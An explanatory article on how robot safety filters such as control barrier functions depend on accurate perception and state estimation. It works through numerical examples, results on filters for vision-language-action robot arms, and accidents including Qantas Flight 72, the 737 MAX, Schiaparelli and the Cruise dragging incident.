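# How robot safety filters depend on accurate perception and state estimation

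## What a safety filter is and what its guarantee assumes

A safety filter is a part of a robot's control system that checks each action before the robot takes it and alters or replaces any action that would lead to harm. In a warehouse vehicle, for instance, a planner may pick the quickest route to a shelf. The filter sits between the planner and the motors, passing most commands through unchanged but braking or steering when a command would end in a collision. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the main designs and found that they all do two jobs: monitoring, which decides whether a proposed action is safe, and intervention, which changes the action when it is not.

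Engineers value filters because many come with a proof that a robot which starts out safe will stay safe, whatever commands the planner sends. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. A real robot has to estimate its state in that model from sensor readings, which can be wrong.

### The robot, its controller and its state

The filter checks the actions of another part of the system, called the nominal controller. This can be a hand-written planner or a human driver. *Safety with Agency* (2025), for example, describes a filter for motorsport that alters the driver's actions as little as possible. Increasingly, the nominal controller is a learned policy, a neural network that turns observations directly into actions. For robot arms, the leading kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on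 top of the cabinet") and outputs movements of the hand. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists several such models and notes that researchers have recently begun to put safety filters on them.

The case for a filter is stronger when the policy is learned, because nobody can prove in advance what a large network will do in a scene unlike its training data. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add that retraining a policy to be safe takes substantial resources and makes safety just one more term in a reward, whereas a filter attaches to the finished policy and imposes a hard limit. Hsu and colleagues show that, with an ideal filter, designers can build the nominal controller for the task alone, and the controller and filter together will still perform the task as well as any safe controller could.

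The filter is defined in terms of the state, x, a list of numbers sufficient to predict how the robot and its surroundings will move. For a wheeled robot, the list might include its position and speed and those of the people nearby. The robot cannot measure x exactly, so its software computes a state estimate, x̂, from cameras, laser scanners or odometry (calculating the distance travelled from the motion of the wheels or legs). The difference between x̂ and x is the estimation error.

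### The barrier condition

A state can be free of collision and still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that hasn't hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A useful safe set must therefore exclude both crashes and the states from which no action can prevent one. The set should also be forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in it never leaves.

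The commonest way to enforce this uses a control barrier function, or CBF. The designer chooses a smooth function h that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set, so that h(x) measures how much room is left. The designer also needs a model of the robot's motion:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the action, f(x) is the change that would happen with no action at all, and g(x) describes how the action adds to it. The filter accepts an action only if

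L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term, L_f h(x), is the rate at which h would change if u were zero (formally, the gradient of h multiplied by f). The second, L_g h(x)u, is the rate of change that the action adds. Their sum is ḣ, the total rate of change of h. The last term contains α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0; designers often use a constant times h. The condition is therefore ḣ ≥ −α(h). Deep inside the safe set, where h is large, the robot may approach the boundary quickly. The permitted speed of approach shrinks as h shrinks, and at the boundary h may not decrease.

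*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces that last requirement to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease on its boundary. The modern condition extends the rule to the whole set, which lets a filter slow the robot gradually instead of stopping it abruptly at the boundary.

Usually many actions satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to what the nominal controller wanted, u_nom:

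minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

If u_nom already satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged. The constraint is linear in u, so the problem can be solved quickly. On the robot arm of Hu and colleagues, solving it took 0.356 milliseconds per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

Consider a robot driving straight at a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, v its speed, and u its acceleration, with maximum braking of 2 m/s². For robots with limited actuators, Ames and colleagues choose an emergency manoeuvre and define h as the smallest clearance the robot would have while carrying it out. Here the manoeuvre is full braking, which takes v²/4 metres, so h = d − v²/4. Then L_f h is −v and L_g h is −v/2. With α(h) = 10h, a robot travelling at 1 m/s must keep u ≤ 20h − 2. The filter lets it hold that speed until h falls to 0.1,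 which is 35 cm from the wall. The filter then brakes, gently at first, and would apply the full 2 m/s² if h reached zero.

### Two other ways to build a filter

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the worst case. Take a margin m(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and imagine a game. The robot tries to keep the margin up while an adversary, standing in for wind, worn motors or a reckless driver, tries to push it down. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both play as well as possible from state x. It satisfies

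V(x) = min{ m(x), max_u min_d V(x′) },

where d is now the adversary's move and x′ is the next state. States with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set that exists for that robot and that adversary. The simplest filter of this type lets an action through if V would still be non-negative after the adversary's worst reply, and otherwise substitutes the robot's best defensive move. The drawback is computation. The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit for standard grid methods at six. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, points out that the result carries no guarantee until someone verifies it separately.

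A predictive safety filter checks each action by simulation instead of computing the safe set in advance. At each control cycle, it simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then switching to a fallback, such as full braking. If the simulated path avoids every obstacle and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback, which passed the same test one cycle earlier. The guarantee follows by induction because a safe fallback exists at the start and the filter permits only actions that keep one available. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this general type, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies a related idea to cars at the limit of their grip.

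For the robot and the wall, the barrier function, the worst-case game and the simulated stop all give the same last safe moment to brake, when d = v²/4. In the racing filter, as in the others, the output depends on the desired action and the current state. Each method evaluates its function, or begins its simulation, at whatever state the estimator supplies.

### The four premises

Some critics object that provable safety is an impossible standard, because no machine is safe in all circumstances. Hsu and colleagues call this a misreading. A guarantee sets out the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, and for a safety filter one can write those conditions as the premises of an argument:

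1. The state estimate equals the true state.
2. The dynamics model is right.
3. Every hazard appears in h.
4. In every state the robot reaches, it has an action available that satisfies the condition.

Therefore a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it.

The first premise is easy to overlook because textbook theorems use x for both the robot's actual state and the input to its controller. Researchers who study estimation error state it explicitly. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, write that a CBF "requires exact knowledge of the true state" and that real applications often violate this requirement. The premise also requires the estimate to be current. If a robot is moving at 1 m/s, a position estimate that was exact a tenth of a second ago is now off by 10 cm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, therefore calls for fresh estimates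 with justified uncertainty bounds.

The second premise is that f and g, or the simulator in a predictive filter, accurately describe how the robot moves. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs twice the stopping distance the filter allows for. The worst-case game relaxes this requirement, since the true motion only has to stay within the range of disturbances the designer gave the adversary.

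Premise 4 can fail when the motors are too weak, or when avoiding one obstacle means hitting another. Ames and colleagues derive their basic optimisation by assuming that the robot can apply any action, and treat actuator limits separately. The Hamilton-Jacobi and predictive methods handle this premise better, because V is constructed so that a safe action exists wherever it is non-negative, and a predictive filter carries a tested fallback from one cycle to the next. Neither method helps with premises 1 and 3. If the state estimate is wrong, the filter looks up V for a state the robot is not in, and if an obstacle is missing from the simulation, a predictive filter can approve a stop that hits it.

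Hu and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their safety proof assumes. Their system, AEGIS, adds a barrier filter to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. A second model identifies the single most critical obstacle in the scene. An object detector locates that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras are used to build a 3D point cloud of it. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely noise, fits an ellipsoid around the rest, and computes h as a distance between that ellipsoid and another around the robot's hand. The theorem guarantees that the hand will never touch the obstacle, but it assumes "accurate safety assessment, precise point cloud filtering, and complete obstacle representation", which covers most of the perception problem.

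Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation on 32 cluttered scenes, for a total of 1,600 episodes. When the policy commanded only the hand's position, the share of episodes without any collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. When it also commanded rotation, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The arm also completed more of its tasks. Yet despite its proof of collision avoidance, the system still hit something in more than a fifth of the episodes in the easier setting and nearly a third in the harder one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the perception stages, not the control logic: the model identified the wrong obstacle, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the clean-up of the point cloud made it too small. Some collisions involved other links of the arm, which h did not cover, so premise 3 failed and better cameras would not have prevented them.

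The theorem is conditional, so it remains true when its conditions are false, but it then gives the user no reason to expect the robot to stay safe. The filter's own calculations don't reveal the error in the state estimate, because the filter computes h from that same estimate.

### A robot that hits the wall at full speed

A numerical version of the robot-and-wall example illustrates the first premise. The robot starts 2 m from the wall and drives towards it at 1 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. For simplicity, the filter brakes fully at the last safe moment, when the robot has travelled 1.75 m. With a perfect estimate, the robot stops just as it reaches the wall.

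Now suppose the odometry undercounts distance by 18%, the largest drift that *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The estimate would reach the 1.75 m braking point only when the robot had really travelled 1.75/0.82, or 2.13 m, which is 13 cm beyond the wall. The robot therefore hits the wall at its full 1 m/s without having braked. At impact, the estimated distance travelled is 1.64 m, so the filter calculates that 36 cm remain and h is 0.11, and it does not intervene.

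The gradual filter with α(h) = 10h does no better. It would begin to slow the robot at an estimated 1.65 m, when the robot is actually at 2.01 m. A constant smaller than 10 would start the braking earlier and reduce the impact, but the filter would still let the robot move slowly towards an estimated 2 m, which is actually 44 cm behind the wall's surface.

If this robot brakes at the last possible moment, any undercount in its odometry will make it hit the wall. With a 5% undercount, it brakes at a true position of 1.84 m and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. With an undercount above 12.5%, it hits the wall at full speed. If the odometry overcounted by 18%, the robot would brake early and stop 27 cm short, which is a nuisance in a narrow corridor but not dangerous. The dangerous errors are those that place the robot deeper inside the safe set than it really is. A designer would leave a gap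 in front of the wall to allow for them, but the barrier theorem doesn't specify how wide that gap should be.

Ames and colleagues show that the barrier condition also draws a robot back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out, because h is negative outside the set and the condition forces it to rise. This helps a vehicle that has strayed slightly over a lane marking and can detect that it has. It does not help the robot at the wall, because the estimated h was positive throughout and returning to the safe set after the collision would be too late.

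Experiments show the same failure in less artificial settings. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance, with a safe set that limited how far and how fast it could tip. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier filter let the machine leave the safe set. The filter failed again when, instead of adding the shift, they used a vision model to estimate position and tilt from camera images. They had trained the model on 800 labelled images, and its error in that run never exceeded 0.183.

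In *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift*, Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced the failure on a physical rover. A person drove it by remote control, seeing only the rover's video feed and a live map. The filter projected the rover's path half a second ahead for each command and blocked forward or backward motion if that path left the space marked as free on the map. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the filter so that, without drift, the rover stopped within 15 cm of an obstacle. Hsu and colleagues prove that a closely related filter is safe for a robot with "perfect estimation of its own state".

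The operator drove the rover through a narrow tunnel, explored the corridors beyond, and then reversed back into the tunnel. The camera now faced away from the obstacles, so it could not map them again. By then the position estimate had drifted, and the rover backed into an obstacle it had mapped correctly on the way in. At that moment, the operator's screen showed the rover in the middle of the tunnel with free space around it.

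## The kinds of perception error and how each defeats a filter

Perception errors fall into two groups according to how they enter the filter's calculation. Some put a wrong number into a constraint, and others remove a constraint or add one that should not be there. The rover's collision belongs to the first group, because the obstacle it backed into was on its map, and a wider safety margin could have prevented it. A wider margin would not have helped if the camera had never detected the obstacle, because the filter would have had no constraint for it.

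### Errors in a quantity

The robot in the earlier example drives at a wall at 1 m/s and needs 25 cm to stop. If it overestimates its distance from the wall, it brakes too late.

A constant bias is the simplest case. If a laser scanner reads 10 cm too far, the robot brakes when the wall is only 15 cm away and hits it at 0.63 m/s. A delay of 0.1 s has the same effect at the robot's speed before braking, and the error grows to 25 cm if a person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. Unlike a bias, the error from delay shrinks as the robot slows down. Drift grows with distance travelled, so odometry that undercounts by 2% is off by 10 cm after 5 m and by a metre after 50 m.

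Random noise shifts readings in both directions, so averaging reduces it. The mean of 16 independent readings has a quarter of the spread of a single reading. But if those readings cover the last 0.2 s, their mean describes where the robot was about 0.1 s ago, so averaging adds delay unless the software corrects for the robot's motion. Noise affects speed estimates more. Two distance readings taken 0.1 s apart, each up to 2 cm off, can make the speed estimate wrong by 0.4 m/s. If a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² is moving at 1 m/s but estimates its speed at 0.6 m/s, it allows 9 cm to stop when it needs 25 cm.

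Noise can also make a constraint fluctuate. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter that encloses the hazard in an ellipsoid, using a simulated robot arm. With a stationary hazard, the collision rate was 8.81 percentage points higher when the software kept refitting the ellipsoid than when it kept the first fit.

A large enough margin can absorb all of these errors. The designer requires h ≥ m instead of h ≥ 0, where m is at least the largest error in h. For drift, m has to grow with the distance travelled. Even a misplaced constraint with no extra margin offers some protection. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions at 2.5 cm and 73% at 5 cm.

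### Errors of existence

A filter that guards against several hazards computes a separate function h_i for each detected hazard and accepts an action only if every h_i satisfies the barrier condition. Misplacing a hazard changes the value of its h_i, but if the detector misses the hazard entirely, the filter has no h_i for it. Adding a margin of 10 cm or even a metre around every detected hazard will not stop the robot from driving into an undetected box at 1 m/s, unless the box happens to be inside another hazard's margin.

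The opposite error is detecting an object that isn't there. A reflection that looks like an obstacle 25 cm ahead makes the robot brake fully in an empty corridor, and a larger safety margin only makes it brake sooner.

A lost track can cause either kind of error. Suppose the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of a cup moving at 0.2 m/s. If the tracker holds the cup at its last known position, as the one in *Your Model Already Knows* does, the constraint is 30 cm out of place after 1.5 s. If the tracker deletes the cup, the constraint disappears. Trackers can also swap two objects. If the software fixes each object's shape at the start, as that system does, a swap can give a tall bottle the ellipsoid of a small cup.

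A wrong label can also defeat a filter, even when the position is exact. A filter might allow for people moving at 1.5 m/s but assume that furniture stays still. If the perception system labels a crouching person as a cabinet, the filter does not allow for the 75 cm that the person could cover in the half second the robot needs to stop.

Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, measured how an incomplete obstacle list affects safety in the simulated scenes that Hu and colleagues built for AEGIS. They counted an episode as safe if the robot moved no bystander object by more than 1 cm. With the same ellipsoid around the robot's hand, 72.94% of episodes were safe when the filter guarded against one designated obstacle, and 82.75% were safe when it guarded against every eligible object it could find. The longer list also interfered with the task, and the share of episodes that were both safe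 and successful fell from 55.56% to 46.25%. Even the longer list could omit objects, because the detector's vocabulary was limited to ten fixed phrases, such as "bottle", "bowl" and "blue moka pot", and an object that it matched to none of them would get no constraint.

### Position relative to the hazard

To avoid a collision, the robot needs the hazard's position relative to itself, but not necessarily the position of either in the building. Suppose the robot is at position p along a corridor, the hazard is at o, and the robot estimates its own position as p + e, where e is the localisation error.

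If a scanner on the robot sees the hazard, it measures the distance o − p directly. The software may then map the hazard by adding this distance to the robot's estimated position, p + e, which puts the hazard at o + e instead of o. The error e cancels when the filter subtracts the same p + e to find the distance.

If the hazard comes from a floor plan, the map gives its true position, o. The robot's estimated position is p + e, where p is its true position and e is the error. The filter computes the distance to the hazard as o − (p + e), which is the true distance minus e. A robot that estimates its position as 30 cm behind its real one calculates that it has 30 cm more room than it does.

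The rover was an intermediate case because it had made the map itself. If its localisation error was e₁ when it mapped the obstacle and e₂ when it came back, the distance it calculated was wrong by e₂ − e₁, the drift since it had last seen the obstacle. Turning the camera towards the obstacle would have removed that error. This wouldn't work for hazards that the sensors detect poorly, such as a glass door, or for a forbidden zone that exists only on the map.

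For the robot arms in AEGIS and *Your Model Already Knows*, the hand's position comes from the arm's own sensors, while the obstacle's position comes from cameras, including a fixed one outside the arm. An error in that camera's assumed position or angle therefore shifts the obstacle's estimated position relative to the hand's. If the camera's direction is off by one degree, an obstacle 1.5 m away from it appears 2.6 cm out of place. Agarwal's tracker measures only how far the hazard has moved since the start, which cancels any fixed offset in the tracker but not an error in the ellipsoid's initial placement.

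*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes another approach, in which a neural network learns to imitate a barrier filter. Once deployed, the network works from colour images without localising the robot or estimating the obstacles' state. This removes localisation error, but the network can still misjudge a scene. The paper leaves transfer to unseen environments for future work.

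### Why learned perception does not behave like random noise

Engineers often model a measurement as the true value plus Gaussian noise that has zero mean and a fixed spread and is independent of earlier errors. This describes electrical noise in a range sensor reasonably well, but it describes a neural network's errors poorly.

Dean and colleagues write the estimate as x̂ = x + e(x), which makes the error a function of the state. The network's error is the same each time it receives the same image. If a robot stands still in front of a wall that its network places 10 cm too far away, averaging a hundred nearly identical frames still gives a distance about 10 cm too large.

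The difference is larger for missed objects. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive frames once in 100,000 sequences. If it misses people because they wear dark coats against dark walls, the next four frames will look much like the first, and the chance of five misses could be close to 10%. A designer who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 10,000.

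The size of the error also varies with the situation. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, note that the errors of learned vision systems depend largely on their training data and grow when lighting, occlusion or operating conditions differ from those in the data. They replace the usual measurement model with z = (1 + p)ℓ(x) + v, where z is the sensor reading, ℓ(x) is what a perfect sensor would read, v is ordinary noise, and p is a random proportion whose mean can be nonzero. If p is 5%, a distance reading is 5 cm too long at 1 m and 50 cm too long at 10 m, before adding v.

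That formula still assumes the error follows a simple trend. Yun and Azizan (2025) note in *ATOM-CBF* that when inputs are unlike the training data, the true error can far exceed the bound the filter assumes. Tests on images from familiar scenes do little to reveal this problem.

### Filters that take their hazards from vision-language models

A vision-language-action policy doesn't produce a list of obstacles, so a filter beneath it has to get one elsewhere. AEGIS and Agarwal's filter both use a vision-language model to name the hazard. This step took 1.1 seconds on the laptop Agarwal used, more than twenty control cycles, and both systems run it only at the start of an episode.

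A list of obstacle positions recorded only at the start goes out of date if anything moves. *Your Model Already Knows* compares two filters in simulation. The first received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The second used a learned segmentation model to locate the objects at every step, and used the policy's internal attention to identify which object the robot was reaching for, so as not to treat it as an obstacle. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, when the obstacles stayed still, the robot collided in 21% of episodes with the first filter and 27% with the second. When an obstacle moved, the robot collided in 71% of episodes with the first filter, barely better than the 76% with no filter. With the second, whose positions were imperfect but current, the rate stayed at 27%. The two filters also differed in which objects they guarded against, so outdated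 positions may not explain the whole gap.

Agarwal separated the sources of error more carefully by replacing simulator data with real perception software one stage at a time. The hazard slid 30 cm during each episode, and any disturbance of more than 1 mm counted as a collision.

| Source of the hazard's shape and starting position | Source of its motion | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
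| No filter | None | 45.99% |
| Image detector | None (position frozen at the start) | 30.29% |
| Image detector | Tracking in the camera image | 22.44% |
| Image detector | Simulator | 20.19% |
| Simulator | Simulator | 18.43% |

With tracking, imperfect perception added only four percentage points to the collision rate. Most of the remaining collisions also happened with perfect information, so they must have other causes. Agarwal's filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, for example, and it executes the policy's original action whenever the optimisation has no solution.

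English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, took obstacle positions from the simulator and corrected the policy's next ten actions while the policy was still generating them. The robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes, so it still collided in about one in six despite having exact positions. They cite unguarded parts of the arm and ellipsoids that allow too little clearance as causes. They compare their result with 77.85% for AEGIS, but that figure matches the one Hu and colleagues obtained with their full perception system, so some of the five-point advantage may come from the exact positions.

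These results qualify the claim by Hu and colleagues that AEGIS's failures were mostly due to perception. Zhen and colleagues reached 97.38% safe episodes by modelling the whole arm and the object it held, with shapes reconstructed from camera images. However, their filter received from the simulator a list of the objects the task required the robot to touch, and they did not model uncertainty in the reconstructed shapes. The simulated tests also use clean depth images, so they probably understate how much perception errors weaken a filter on a real robot. On a physical arm, Agarwal counted contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but there were too few episodes to separate the causes.

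Average collision rates can also hide errors of existence. When Agarwal replaced a corrected description of the hazard with the name the vision-language model chose, the collision rate stayed at 22.44%. Yet in six of the 624 episodes, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object. *VLAN* (2026), a study of navigation instructions for pedestrians, found that models mentioned the obstacle in 70–96% of cases and matched its detailed category in 61–75%. A filter that builds its list of obstacles from the model's text would have no constraint for an obstacle the model didn't mention, even if the model saw it.

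Labels matter even more when the danger isn't a collision. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that stops a robot from carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The forbidden region is empty air, so a depth camera can't detect it. Instead, an image model labels each object, and the language model GPT-4o identifies which combinations are dangerous. If the image model mislabels the laptop as a tray, the filter may have no constraint against carrying water over it.

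Brunke and colleagues tested the language model on a set of more than 50 constraints. When they asked for all the constraints of a scene at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of those it proposed were correct. Asking about one pair of objects at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%, so the filter missed very few constraints, but two in five of those it had were unnecessary. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the team adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data.

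On the real arm, the robot violated no constraints in 40 trajectories with the full filter. With a filter that considered only geometry, it violated them up to 65% of the time, depending on the scene and the object it held. But Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of constraints that their own system had generated, so a hazard that the language model overlooked would not have counted.

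## Accidents in which automated protection acted on a wrong state

Automatic systems acting on a wrong state have injured airline passengers, dragged a pedestrian under a car and crashed a Mars lander. Investigators have reconstructed several of these accidents almost second by second, so readers can trace a wrong value from the sensor to the brakes or control surfaces.

In some of the accidents, the vehicle was safe until the automatic system intervened and caused the harm. In others, the vehicle was heading for a collision and the system acted too late or not at all, like the filter that let the robot hit the wall at full speed. A system that acts on weaker evidence misses fewer real hazards but reacts to more false ones, so designers often have to trade one kind of failure against the other.

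Only some of these systems were safety filters in the strict sense. Their designers relied on testing and engineering analysis, not on an invariance theorem, so the accidents don't refute any theorem. They do show how the premises of such theorems fail in working machines. They can't be used to estimate how often protection fails, because there are no accident reports for the cases where it worked.

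### Protection against a stall that was not happening

A wing stalls when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Airliners measure this angle, called the angle of attack, and some automatically lower the nose when the angle gets too high.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising towards Perth at 37,000 feet with an angle of attack of about 2.3°. Three units supplied that angle to the flight control computers. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout the flight, but unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), concluded that unit 1's processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another.

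The computers compared all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. To guard against spikes, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds if unit 1 or 2 departed sharply from the others, then accepted the next readings as valid. This worked for a single spike, but on Flight 72 a second spike was under way when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Unit 1 read 50.6° and unit 2 read 2.3°, so the calculated angle jumped to 26°. Stall protection would have switched itself off if the calculated angle had exceeded 30°. Unit 1's raw reading was far above that limit, but averaging brought the calculated angle below it.

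Two functions then moved the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. Stall protection commanded 4° of nose-down movement. The other function, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

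Premise 1, that the state estimate equals the true state, failed even though two of the three units supplied the correct angle. The stall protection was close to a strict safety filter because it left the pilots' commands alone until the angle crossed a threshold and then overrode them. The compensating function was part of the ordinary control law, so more than half of the harmful command came from outside the filter.

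Airbus told the investigators it had assumed the software could cope with any fault in a single unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the specification or the safety assessment. The ATSB doubted that stating the assumption would have helped much, because Airbus had already considered the faulty outputs it knew about and nobody had seen this faulty output before.

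The accident was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for an event of that severity. Airbus still rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second hold and to reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings fluctuate too much. Northrop Grumman, which made the units, tightened their self-tests.

The Boeing 737 MAX had much weaker defences against a false angle of attack. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down at high angles, relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor had an error of 21°. In March 2019, a false reading from the left sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

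The spikes on the Qantas flight each lasted less than a second, but the error on the Boeings persisted, so MCAS could act again after the pilots had countered it. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* (SKYbrary) describes four nose-down activations on the Ethiopian flight, which the crew eventually could not oppose. The pilots also had little chance of diagnosing the fault. *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (Congressional Research Service) notes that neither aircraft had an indicator for a possible sensor failure, and that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Cranfield University, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the single sensor.

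The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) identified three faults in MCAS when it reviewed the aircraft's return to service: MCAS depended on one sensor, repeated its commands after each reset, and had too much authority over the tail. Only the first concerns the state estimate, while the other two determined how much damage a wrong estimate could do. Recovery would have been far easier for the pilots if MCAS had issued a single limited command based on the same false angle.

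Like a safety filter, MCAS overrode pilots based on an estimated state, but it did not compare a proposed action with a safe set. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of a system that improves the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack.

Boeing's redesign limits MCAS's total authority. It also compares two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree, because the computer cannot tell which one is wrong. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, as Leeham News explains in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. A robot that depends on a filter to avoid hitting people cannot safely keep moving with the filter off.

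### A lander that calculated it was underground

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli was descending to Mars under its parachute. ESA (2016) reported in *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* that the unit measuring the lander's rotation reached its maximum reading shortly after the parachute opened. The software mishandled this and calculated a badly wrong attitude, the direction in which the lander was pointing. The radar altimeter worked correctly, but it measured distance along its beam, and the software needed the attitude to convert that distance into a height. Because the attitude was wrong, the software calculated that the lander was below the ground.

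Schiaparelli's software released the parachute early, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on its surface systems while the lander was still about 3.7 km up. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

The landing sequence depended on the state estimate just as a safety filter does, although no separate controller was proposing actions for it to check. A better radar would not have saved the craft. Premise 2, that the dynamics model is right, also failed. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the inquiry criticised the computer modelling of the parachute's motion, and its members believed the craft could still have landed safely if the software had included other checks. One simple check would have been to reject a negative height, which is impossible for a lander that is still falling. The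 inquiry recommended more checks for the next ExoMars lander, according to Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the taxi had correctly classified and tracked her and the other car before the impact, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

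The taxi's software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so it was programmed to pull over when it could have stayed where it was. Smart Cities Dive reports that the taxi moved off at up to 12 km/h and dragged the woman it had hit about 6 m.

The software had also lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024) reported that most of her body was outside the view of the taxi's lidar, the laser sensor it used to detect objects. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Premise 1 therefore failed for the type of collision, and premise 3, that every hazard appears in h, failed for the woman under the car. If a person disappears from the sensors at the moment of an impact, she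 is most likely under or against the vehicle, but the software didn't infer this.

The pull-over resembled the fallback in a predictive safety filter. Simulating it first would not have helped, because a simulation without the woman in it would have shown a clear path to the kerb. Stopping in place would clearly have been safer in this case, though it may not be in general.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. In November, Cruise recalled its 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them stationary after a similar collision. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024).

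### Braking for obstacles that are not there

Automatic emergency braking is the most widespread road technology that works like a safety filter. It leaves the driver in control until it calculates that a collision is imminent, and then brakes. If it detects an obstacle that doesn't exist, premise 1 fails and the car brakes sharply on an open road, where the vehicle behind may hit it. A system that monitors only the road ahead has no constraint for that vehicle, so premise 3 fails too.

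The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated this fault in vehicles from several manufacturers. In 2019 it was examining more than 840 complaints about the Nissan Rogue, with reports of 14 crashes and five injuries, according to Claims Journal (2019). Nissan had already offered owners a software update, and NHTSA set out to determine whether that was adequate.

A similar inquiry into two Honda models began with 46 complaints, including reports of three crashes or fires and two injuries (Insurance Journal, 2024). By the time NHTSA escalated it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before a possible recall, Honda had acknowledged 412 reports. Some complainants alleged that dealership staff had dismissed the braking as normal operation (Accardi, *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes*).

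In October 2025, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 250,000 Daimler trucks (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The agency had reviewed 347 reports that might relate to false braking, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 8 km/h. NHTSA found that three versions of the Detroit Assurance braking system failed at similar rates, while Wabco's OnGuard drew significantly fewer claims on trucks of the same models and years. This suggests that false braking depends partly on the design of the braking system, not only on how complicated the roads are.

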